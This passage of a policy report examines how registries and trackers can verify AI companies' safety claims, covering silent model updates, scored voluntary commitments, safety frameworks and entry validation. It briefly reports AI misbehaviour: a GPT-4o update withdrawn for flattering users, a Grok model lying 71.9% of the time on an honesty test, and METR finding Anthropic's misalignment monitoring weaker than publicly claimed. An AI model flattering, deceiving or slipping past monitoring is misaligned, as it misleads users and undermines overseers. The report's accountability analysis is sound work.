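None of this is binding in Germany. In a March statement to the German parliament, Sombetzki (2026) criticised a bill on the EU's AI Act for not creating a national register that goes beyond voluntary efforts such as MaKI.

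### AI models that change under the same name

Companies that sell access to AI models can change a model much more often than an agency replaces a tool. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a "silent update" as any change that significantly alters how a product already in service responds to its users and that the company has not publicly disclosed. The company may change the model itself or the software around it, such as a safety filter, the standing instructions given to the model, or the rule that decides which model answers a question.

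Companies publish safety tests in model cards and similar documents, and readers assume that the tests describe the product they are using. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether an outsider could confirm this. Using only public documents and ordinary access, they scored nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs and the retirement of old models. They also scored seven hosting companies, which run other developers' models, on four further questions. One person did the scoring, and a second checked the evidence for each score.

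| What the developer does | Developers, of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Publishes safety test results with figures | 7 |
| Publishes a list of which dated version each general name now points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version that it tested | 1 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the version in service is the one tested | 0 |

Anthropic is the only developer that names the version it tested, and only in part, because some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal versions. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Nothing in the document connects these names, so an auditor can't tell which dated version produced the results.

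The study measured disclosure and did not count silent updates, so it can't show how often they happen. In its clearest example of a changing model, DeepSeek disclosed the changes. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while DeepSeek put ten successive releases behind it and recorded them in its public release notes. Still, a registry entry that identified the system only as "deepseek-chat" would have been out of date within months.

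The same name can also mean different things at different companies. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own service does not. Hosting companies also store models at reduced numerical precision to save money, which can affect the answers. Of the seven, only Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model.

Outsiders could test for changes by asking a model the same questions every week. But six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or restrict competitive use in ways that might cover such tests.

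Replicate, another hosting company, has a partial solution. It identifies each version by a content hash, a code calculated from the files that changes whenever the files do. An evaluator who records the code can later request the identical version. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the requested version, but the method rules out accidental changes, and a registry could add the code as a field.

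### Version histories in clinical trials

ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every version of an entry on a public history page, which lists the versions by date and can show any two side by side with the differences marked. Sponsors can't delete a registered trial. They must update its entry at least once a year, and within 30 days for some changes, such as a halt in recruitment. If a trial has passed its expected completion date and the sponsor hasn't verified its status for two years, the site changes the status to "unknown".

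An entry's history matters most for a trial's outcomes, the measurements that researchers promise in advance to judge a treatment by. Researchers who measure twenty things and report only the three that came out well can make a useless drug look effective. A dated entry from before the trial lets readers catch this practice, called outcome switching.

In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) set out to compare every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks with its protocol, if that was public before the trial, and otherwise with its registry entry. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without declaring them. The journals published only 23 of the 58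 letters.

An undeclared change to a trial's primary outcome can be innocent, for example if a measuring device broke, but the direction of the changes suggests that many are not. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found that the registered and published primary outcomes differed in 46 of 147 properly registered trials. In 19 of the 23 trials where they could judge the effect of the change, it favoured a statistically significant result. A checker can test reclassified AI uses for the same one-sidedness, though the standard for what the reporting body gains is less clear than in trials.

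In later work, Martin Holst and colleagues (2023) used registry version histories to examine 1,746 trials at German university hospitals. They found that in 23% of the trials, researchers had edited the primary outcome in the registry after the trial began. In 8%, they had changed, added or removed a whole outcome. The published articles seldom mentioned these edits.

A version history therefore makes changes visible but doesn't prevent them. The five journals' editors could have opened the registry entries before accepting the articles, but evidently few of them compared the two closely. A history also starts with the first version, so it can't show that the original promise was vague or that someone registered a system only after it had caused trouble. And because it records only edits, the translation service's history would have shown no problem during the months when its entry was wrong.

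### The minimum record of changes

Four additions would let a reader trace most of the changes described here.

| What the operator adds | What it would have made clear |
|---|---|
| A persistent identifier, with links between entries that an agency renames, merges or splits | Which of the 801 unlinked entries from 2024 describe tools that still exist |
| Every past version, showing when the system changed and when the entry did | That the VA once described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score |
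| A reason for each reclassification | Why 18 uses went straight from the top group to "not high-impact" |
| An expiry date | That nobody had confirmed the translation service's status since it went into use |

The record also has to keep deleted entries, or deletion becomes the easiest way to escape it. The registry's questions need their own history, listing each one the operator added, dropped or reworded. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether an agency withdrew an answer or OMB stopped asking for it.

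When an agency gives reasons for changing an entry's category, Das and colleagues recommend that it state the old and new categories, the office responsible, the evidence, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. The last item is the most useful because it is a specific claim. If an agency states that the system changed, a checker can ask for the technical record of the change. If agencies gave only a free-text reason, they would soon fall back on stock sentences.

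When an entry expires, its label should change but the entry should stay in the registry. Otherwise, an agency could remove an awkward tool from the list by ignoring the reminders. ClinicalTrials.gov's "unknown" status is a good model, though its two-year threshold is too long for AI. A year would suit most uses, and the four months in Lorenz's proposal would be reasonable for high-impact ones. Each confirmation should take a named official a minute or two, or officials will confirm whole lists without reading them.

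Some changes need attention before the expiry date. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log any change to a component such as a filter or a standing instruction, update their documents when a model's answers to a fixed set of questions drift measurably, and repeat the safety tests when its capabilities jump. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and a company could tune a model to keep its answers to those questions stable while its other answers drift. Logging component changes needs no threshold, so a registry could adopt that proposal immediately.

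Most of this tracing takes little work for the US inventory. OMB already publishes the combined file on GitHub, which keeps every past version of a file, and could post agencies' later corrections there instead of leaving them on dozens of agency websites. Until it does, outsiders can save a copy of each agency's file when it appears and again after each deadline. The Internet Archive sometimes has old copies of pages that outsiders did not save, and Abraham and Bucknall used such copies to reconstruct what developers had published up to a year earlier.

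## Testing whether a company's stated practice is real

A version history shows what a company has said and when, but not whether the company does what it says. To test that, a checker has to know what would count as evidence against the claim, and most company promises are too vague for the checker to tell.

### Turning a promise into a question

In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power. The promise is also hard to test, because almost any company could claim to have an off switch.

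The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its survey asks whether a company can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and whether it has successfully tested this in the past 12 months, including on models its own staff use. This is a much better question because it specifies an action, a time limit, a scope and a testing period, so an honest company might have to answer no.

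OpenAI replied that it can roll models back quickly, citing a GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Users could see that rollback, which makes it better evidence than a policy document. But it doesn't show whether OpenAI can roll back a model within 12 hours, or roll back internal models.

A checker can rewrite other promises in the same way.

| Promise | Question | Evidence that could settle it |
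|---|---|---|
| Shutdown mechanisms | Has the company returned a deployed model to an earlier version within 12 hours in the past year? | A dated log of the drill, or a rollback that users noticed |
| Independent audits | Which outside body examined which version of the model, and did it finish before release? | A report that the outside body signed and published |
| Protecting model weights | Can only staff with a stated need copy the weights? | An outside assessor's comparison of the access list with job roles |

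Independent audits are a focus of the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

It's best to write down the question, and what evidence would make the answer "no", before reading anything the company has published. Otherwise it is easy to treat whatever the company wrote as the answer.

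### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough test of this kind covers an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

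Some of the wording was too vague to score directly. Companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, so Wang and colleagues checked whether each company named such a team and documented that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed.

Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. When they disagreed, the whole team discussed and decided the score.

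The two raters agreed on 363 of the 480 yes-or-no answers, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people answering at random, each saying yes about half the time, would agree on about half the answers. The 117 disagreements also average about seven per company, so small gaps in the ranking mean little, such as the one between OpenAI in first place with 25 of 30 and Anthropic in second with 24.

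The average company scored 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies at the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made images and audio | 92.2% | 14 of 16 had full marks |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | 8 of 16 had zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 11 of 16 had zero |

One passage of the paper gives 22.9% for model weights, but the individual company scores come to 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Google and Amazon must have met one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48.

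The watermarking score is too high, because companies that make no images or audio received full marks for a commitment that didn't apply to them. Signatories that largely don't develop models scored zero on the model weights commitment, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it makes little sense for them. Palantir, which mainly sells software that runs other companies' models, has full marks for watermarking and none for weights. Leaving out both commitments would lower its score from 11 of 30 (37%) to 7 of 23 (30%). A separate "not applicable" state, like the one Das and colleagues used for the US inventory, would have avoided both problems.

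### What a zero means

In this study, a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of a practice. The company might not follow the practice, or it might follow it without saying so. The researchers might also have missed a page, since companies often bury documents or take them down.

One objection is that the study measured disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. It accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, so a zero on any of the other 23 doesn't show that a company broke its promise. The scores give this objection some support. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Large developers may well be safer, but they also have more staff to write documents, and the Forum publishes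 reports partly to help its members meet voluntary commitments.

Wang and colleagues reply that it is fair to judge companies on what they publish, because the companies made these promises publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. They accept that full openness about security could help a thief, but argue that some disclosure must be possible because at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights. This is convincing for disclosing that an insider-threat programme exists, which would help a thief very little, but less so for disclosing its details.

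A zero is stronger evidence that a company lacks a practice when that practice would normally be visible. A reward for reporting flaws can't work unless outsiders know about it, so the eight zeros for that commitment are strong evidence that those companies had no such scheme for AI. A company could have tight control over its weights without disclosing it, so the eleven zeros for that commitment are weak evidence that controls were missing.

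Scores of one can also be misleading, though this gets less attention. Wang and colleagues used only company documents, so a one means that a company has described a practice, and the description could be false. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

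The study therefore does not verify companies' practices, but it does show which promises have no public evidence behind them, so a buyer or regulator can ask about those first. A tracker that copies the method should label its two scores "documented" and "no public evidence found", because readers will take "kept" and "broken" literally.

A checker should also send each company any scores of zero it received before publishing them, though few are likely to reply. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) studied what 200 of the world's largest companies say publicly about AI risks, and the researchers invited the companies to correct errors or add missing documents. Their emails reached 173 companies, and 16 responded.

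### Counting the Seoul frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). The signatories' main promise was to publish a safety framework setting out how they will assess the risks of their models and when they would decide not to deploy a model.

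Whether a company has published a safety framework is easier to check than whether it kept its White House promises, because a framework is either public or it isn't. Trackers still disagree, mainly because they have to decide what counts as a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists 12 published frameworks and records which of nine elements each contains. One element is capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

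IBM has published a summary of its approach, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's list of 12 includes neither. Samsung could argue that its framework fits the products it sells, but the Seoul promise was about frontier models. IBM's summary shows that the company has an approach to safety but may leave out what would stop a release. A checker can ask whether each document, whatever its title, names a condition under which the company would not deploy a model.

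METR's comparison shows how much the total depends on such a rule.

| What counts as keeping the promise | Signatories, of 20 |
|---|---|
| A policy in METR's comparison, or IBM's or Samsung's document | 14 |
| A policy in METR's comparison | 12 |
| One that also has conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| One that has those conditions and capability thresholds | 8 |
| One that has all nine elements | 6 |

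The nine policies with conditions for halting deployment come closest to what the companies promised. Magic, Cohere and Nvidia have published policies without such conditions.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns for stricter AI safety, graded companies on whether they had policies and how good those policies were. Its report card covered the original 16 companies and came out in February 2025, just after their deadline. Ten had not publicly met every part of the promise, and six received an F. Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten, yet both are on METR's list from ten months later. Timing partly explains the difference for xAI, whose first draft consisted largely of placeholders and was followed by a fuller version in August 2025.

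Letter grades are easy to report but hard to reproduce, and an F could mean a bad policy or no policy. METR's list of elements is more useful to a checker because anyone can look for the same element in the same document. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 policies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They also published a quotation and their reasoning for each score. All of these exercises cover only the text of the policies, so they can't show whether a company follows its framework.

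The Future of Life Institute asks companies whether they have carried out their frameworks, but admits that it can't verify the answers and "must assume official reports are truthful". This affects its records. Its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on xAI's own survey answer. In 2026 xAI did not answer the survey, and its status fell to "in progress". Google DeepMind answered in 2026 that its framework was "fully implemented", but the index's table lists it as in progress.

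The 2025 edition also recorded a published framework for the Chinese developer Z.ai. In 2026 Z.ai told the institute that it had no official framework, and the new edition lists none. Z.ai isn't among METR's 12 either, so the 2025 entry was probably a mistake. Trackers are registries too, so they also need corrections and a version history.

As of 3 June 2026, Z.ai and Mistral had signed at Seoul but had published no framework. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may have a document that the public can't read. Inflection, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had no policy in METR's December 2025 comparison. Any of them could have published one since, so a checker should visit their websites again before calling them late.

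### When a company edits or breaks its policy

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy that dropped its earlier commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. A tracker with a single column for "framework published" would not have shown this change, because the company had a published framework before and after.

The Midas Project records such changes, and alleged breaches, on a dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of these cases and gives Anthropic's side. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created great pressure to declare that a model lacked dangerous abilities, because finding them could have forced a costly slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.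 His argument is serious, because a strict promise that nobody outside can check gives a company a reason to measure badly. But outside checks on the measurements would also relieve some of that pressure while keeping the promise in place.

Finding the edits is the easy part. Open Terms Archive's *genai eu* collection has checked 56 policy documents from 12 AI providers twice a day since November 2025. It focuses on providers' rules for using their products, so a checker who cares about safety frameworks should check that it includes them, or run a similar script on the 12 policies in METR's comparison. The script only needs to save a copy of each file and compare the text.

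Someone still has to judge whether an edit weakened the promise. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. Because companies didn't keep adequate change logs, outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. A checker can compare the old and new wording to see whether the new version allows any action that would have broken the old one. The new wording of Anthropic's pause commitment does.

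Breaches are harder to establish, even when the promise includes a number. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding, so the policy apparently left room to argue about which models it covered. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three percentage points either way, so a score that close to the limit can't show with any confidence whether the model met it. The policy should have stated a margin of error as well as the limit.

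The Google case depends on which model was running. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing is consistent with this, but an outsider can't prove it without an identifier for the exact version in use.

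Google's survey answers to the Future of Life Institute contain a smaller example of the same problem. Asked whether it had released the same version it tested, Google chose the option that it had modified the model further and described all the changes in the documentation. Google added in a note that the changes were very minor and that the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card didn't mention them. It regards the earlier Gemini 3.0 Pro as its last "new" model for this purpose, and that model's longer report includes more detail. Anyone who recorded only the chosen option would miss that the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card left the changes out.

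OpenAI and two outside critics disagreed about the wording of its framework. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as having high cybersecurity capability, which under the framework appeared to require safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure. The critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear, and nobody has the job of deciding who is right.

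The Midas Project exists to criticise AI companies, so a registry shouldn't copy its findings into an entry without checking them. Its cases are useful because each one gives a dated promise, a dated event and the company's reply. A checker can confirm each of these separately and let readers judge whether the company kept its promise.

### The Hiroshima reports

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) questionnaire has a different problem. It asks companies broad questions that they answer in their own words, and the answers are difficult to check. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Brookings, 2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports that companies had filed by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people in the AI field, and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework.

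The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk assessment to labelling AI-made content. It sets no page limit, and reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. About a third referred readers back to the company's earlier answers instead of answering each question separately, and a third relied heavily on links to outside pages. Several companies marked multiple questions "not applicable". TELUS Digital did so for several sections, saying it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

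The companies' answers also differed in scope. Thirteen wrote about the whole company, ten mixed company policy with particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers (organisations that use AI), while the rest took mixed or other approaches. A reader comparing two companies' answers on testing may therefore be comparing one's policy with the other's product.

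Bogen and colleagues found most answers too general to verify. Companies rarely separated practices they had adopted from ones they were planning or piloting. They described red-teaming programmes, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but seldom gave error rates or other results. The form is partly at fault, because many questions ask only whether an organisation does something, so a company that does it badly can truthfully answer yes. The developers under the most public scrutiny often gave less detail than they could have and cited their own documents.

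There is a decent case for keeping the form flexible. The 24 companies included 18 large firms and three with fewer than ten employees, and they ranged from model developers to telephone companies and consultants. Questions strict enough for OpenAI would be irrelevant to a consultancy with eight staff, or impossible for it to answer. Bogen and colleagues report that answering the questions helped companies find gaps in their own procedures and agree on who was responsible for what, a benefit that doesn't depend on outsiders reading the answers. They also warn that demanding too much detail could discourage smaller firms. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested scoring the reports, participants objected.

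Climate reporting gives some reason to be patient with voluntary reporting. Saeri and colleagues describe how companies first reported emissions inconsistently, then followed a common framework, and eventually came under legal requirements. After the UK required listed companies to report emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. But reporting was already mandatory by then, so the cut is weaker evidence for voluntary reporting than it looks.

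Take-up is also uneven among the organisations whose reports matter most. Of the nine developers in the *AI Safety Index*, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed a report by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. When Bogen and colleagues reviewed the framework, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop it had filed.

In version 2.0 (May 2026), the secretariat began checking for unanswered questions and broken links, but not for accuracy. "Not applicable" can still pass as an answer, and a link that works when filed may lead to a different text a year later.

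A compromise would keep the open questions and add a few fixed ones. For each practice, the company would state whether it is planned, in pilot or in use, and since when. It would also name any outside body that had examined the practice and link to the findings. Bogen and colleagues recommend something close to this, asking companies to show which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was, when the review took place, and what it found. A small firm with no auditor could answer "none" in a few seconds, and a reader could sort all 60 current reports by that answer.

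### Rerunning a published score

Some claims include a number that a checker can try to reproduce. This is most practical on model hubs, where anyone can download the model and run it. But many model cards have no evaluation section, so there is no score to test.

*Model Hubs and Beyond*, the study that compared 500 models with their cards, also reported that about 88% of developers had overstated their model's performance. The models only judge whether a text is positive or negative, so the figure shouldn't be applied to large chatbots. A model can also do well on its developer's test data and worse on someone else's, so the figure doesn't show that 88% of developers lied. If a card doesn't name the test data, readers can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or the data differed.

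A checker can separate these causes by running the model twice. The first run uses the developer's test questions and settings. If the score is far lower than the published one, the published score is wrong or the card is missing something important, such as the wording of the prompts. The second run uses new questions of the same type. If the model matches its published score on the old questions but does much worse on the new ones, the developer may have trained it on the old questions, or they may have been unusually easy.

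A small gap between a claimed score and the score on new questions can be due to chance. Suppose a card claims 80% on a test of 500 questions, and the checker writes 500 more. The standard error of each score, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500, or about 1.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2.5 points. A gap of up to about five points could therefore easily be chance, while a gap of 15 points needs another explanation.

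Reruns are harder for models that companies keep on their own servers. Checkers can't be sure which version they are testing, and the developer's terms of service may restrict the test. A registry operator could ask companies to permit reruns of any test whose score they publish in an entry. The operator can still list a company that refuses, with the refusal noted next to the score.

### Checks that need private access

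No rerun or document search can settle some of the most important claims. One is Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. METR examined the claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, and had access to material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the risk report.

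METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

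Someone who read only the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. Someone scoring it as Wang and colleagues scored the White House promises might have given Anthropic full marks for publishing a detailed account. METR's review also separates a conclusion from the reasons for it, which a yes-or-no indicator can't do. The risk may be low today for a reason that will stop holding as the models improve, so METR's agreement is valid only for a short time and shouldn't be extended to Anthropic's next model.

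Few registries could pay for a review like this, and companies have to agree to it. Registry operators can still record whether one exists. An entry could state the reviewer, the model version, the date, and whether the reviewer saw nonpublic material. It should also link to the reviewer's own text, because a company could truthfully report that METR agreed the risk was low and leave out the rest of METR's findings.

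## Checks made when an entry is submitted

Registry operators cannot commission a review like METR's for every entry, but they can run limited checks on every entry when a reporting body submits it. The people who wrote it are easy to reach then, and the operator can hold the entry back until they fix any problems. Most of these checks cover only the entry itself, so they catch careless errors much better than well-written falsehoods.

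The table runs roughly from the cheapest check to the most expensive.

| Check | Who bears the cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lists and required fields | The operator, once | Blanks, answers outside the allowed options | A wrong choice from the list |
| Honesty declaration | The person filing, for a few seconds | Some deliberate falsehoods | Honest errors |
| Status label | The operator, who must keep it current | Nothing, but it warns readers | Every fault in the entry |
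| Automatic rules | The operator, once, plus upkeep | Contradictions, impossible values, likely duplicates | Plausible falsehoods |
| Staff review | The operator, for every entry | Unclear and empty answers | Plausible falsehoods |
| Proof of identity | Each person who files, and the operator | Invented or stolen names | Lies told by real people |
| Approval before launch | The regulator and the company, for every system | Absent entries, if unapproved systems lose their market | Whatever the regulator does not test |

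### Fixed lists instead of free text

In the 2023 US inventory, agencies described each tool's AI technique in their own words. OMB dropped the question in 2024 and restored it in 2025 with a fixed list of options, such as classical machine learning, generative AI and computer vision. Das and colleagues found that the share of entries naming a technique rose from 44.4% in 2023 to 99.3% in 2025. The list also made the answers easy to count. In 2025, classical machine learning accounted for 70.2% of science entries, and generative AI for 58.2% of information technology entries.

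The list made answers less specific. Some of the 2023 entries named methods such as convolutional neural networks or regression, but "classical machine learning" covers regression and dozens of other methods, and "computer vision" describes a task more than a method. The vaguer answers are also harder to test. A checker with the vendor's manual could show that a tool doesn't use a convolutional neural network, but could rarely show that "computer vision" is wrong. Adding a short text box for the specific method would keep most of the benefits of both the list and the detailed answers.

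It is unclear how much of the jump to 99.3% is due to the list, because the 2025 file also had about five times as many entries as the 2023 file, from more agencies and under new rules. The 2023 release had no data dictionary, so nobody can tell which agencies had to name a technique that year.

The other apparent success is the question about whether an agency's own staff, a contractor or both developed the system. Blanks fell from about one in five required answers in 2024 to under 3% in 2025, after OMB reworded the options and changed which entries required an answer. Most of that fall probably came from the Justice Department. Among 548 linked uses that required an answer in both years, 118 were blank in 2024 and seven in 2025. Based on its share of the new answers across four questions, the Justice Department supplied an estimated 105 of the 116 new answers to this one. Excluding the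 department, about a dozen of some 440 uses were blank in 2024 and seven in 2025. The new options may have helped the Justice Department, but it filled in other fields that year too, so it might have answered this question anyway.

Many of the new answers also went to the vaguest option, a combination of in-house and contractor development. Between 2024 and 2025 the share developed in-house rose from 31.8% to 34.1%, and the share developed by contractors from 35.3% to 37.3%. The share developed by a combination rose from 11.7% to 26.1%, about three quarters of the total increase. Many projects do mix staff and contractors, but "a combination" is also the safest answer for someone who doesn't know.

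OMB could measure the effect of its form by randomly giving half of the entries in each department the old options and the other half the new ones. The split would have to be within departments because one large department can greatly change the total.

A fixed list can also turn an honest but unusual answer into a false one. When VA staff typed "FDA approved" as a stage of development, GAO could see that something was wrong. A menu would have made them pick a stage that didn't apply, and the entry would have looked normal. Operators should read what people type under "other" before they design the next form.

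### Honesty declarations

A registry can easily add a sentence in which the person filing promises to tell the truth, but there is no good reason to move the signature line from the bottom of the form to the top. For years that was the best-known advice about such promises, because Lisa Shu and colleagues reported in 2012 that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top. In 2020 a team that included the original researchers ran larger tests and found no such effect. One of the three experiments in the 2012 paper used the mileage that customers had declared to a car insurer. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines suspect research data, published strong evidence that someone had fabricated those figures, and the journal retracted the paper.

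In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) tested whether promising to be honest reduces cheating. In their study, 21,506 people in Britain and the US played an online game, with money at stake, in which they could evade tax. Some players first took one of 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected, and a comparison group took none.

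Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The other 11 made no significant difference. According to the preprint *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, the best oath nearly halved evasion, which implies that evasion without an oath was a bit under 20%. The best oath's measured effect is probably somewhat too high, because the best of 21 results is usually partly due to luck.

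Neither the experts nor a group of laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, though the experts came closer. An operator therefore can't rely on instinct to choose an oath's wording. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* reports that how and when people make the promise also matters.

The effect that survives is modest. Some oaths, taken just before a chance to cheat, reduce cheating in an online game, but even the best one left about half of the evasion in place. Unlike a player in that game, an official who files a registry entry may gain nothing personally from a false answer, may be signing for colleagues, and will see the same sentence every year until it means very little. The researchers, quoted in BPS Research Digest, present oaths as a cheap option and accept that audits or punishment may work in particular settings.

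A declaration can also be useful without relying on anyone's conscience, because it can name a person. The general attestation in the Hiroshima reports would be more useful if a named official also stated what they did to find out, for example "On 3 March I asked the team that runs this tool whether it is still in use". An auditor can later ask that team about the conversation. Having to write such a sentence also gives the official a reason to ask, so it may catch some honest errors.

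### A label for entries that nobody has checked

AGORA is a database of AI laws and policies run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. Its own editors write the summaries, so it isn't a self-reported registry, but such a registry could copy its practice of marking summaries and thematic tags as "awaiting validation" until a second editor has reviewed them. AGORA also gives the date it collected each text and warns that the official version may have changed since.

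The entry for the Seoul safety commitments shows why readers need the warning. It classifies the commitments as "proposed by a private-sector company, but is not yet enacted". According to its own summary, however, the British and South Korean governments announced promises that companies had already made, and "enacted" doesn't apply to voluntary promises. The options seem to suit bills better than pledges. A second editor would probably have noticed this problem. The entry also leaves out the four companies that joined later, because its text was collected before they did.

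AGORA collected the text in September 2024, and the entry still had the label 19 months later, in April 2026. Labelling an entry does not correct it, and the label can end up replacing the promised review. The operator should therefore publish how many entries are waiting for review and how long the oldest has waited.

Readers will assume that someone has checked every entry without a label, so the operator should say what the check covered. An AGORA editor can compare a summary with the text of the commitments, but that comparison doesn't show whether any company kept them. OECD.AI, where submissions appear before analysts review them, could easily adopt two dated labels, "submitted by the government, not yet reviewed" and "compared with the text of the policy".

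### Automatic rules

ClinicalTrials.gov builds most of its simple checks into the software that sponsors use to enter their data. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that red asterisks mark the required fields and drop-down menus limit the answers. When the software detects an error or a doubtful value, it shows a message with one of four warning levels. Sponsors must resolve every error before they can send the record to staff. The graded warnings are worth copying because a rule that blocked every doubtful value would sometimes reject a true but unusual answer.

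Britain's company register, run by the agency Companies House, shows what gets through without rules like these. Companies House accepted accounts from Novateur International Group Ltd that listed net assets of £100 trillion, including £49 trillion in cash. The entire British economy produces about £3 trillion a year. *Companies House failed to spot a £100 trillion fake company* (2025), published by the small British non-profit Tax Policy Associates, reports that an automated search of the register found hundreds of dubious companies. Tax Policy Associates also built a tool to look for companies posing as banks, which took three minutes to find 16 with fake assets. These searches used public data, so Companies House could have run them before it published the accounts.

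A similar set of rules for the US inventory could work as follows:

- If the date an AI use began is in the past but its stage is still "pre-deployment", ask the agency to correct one of them. The 2025 form has a field for the date.
- If a tool is already in use and an answer contains "will be" or "to be determined", ask for the date when the agency expects to know.
- If the same office already has an entry with a very similar title, show the two together and ask whether they are the same.

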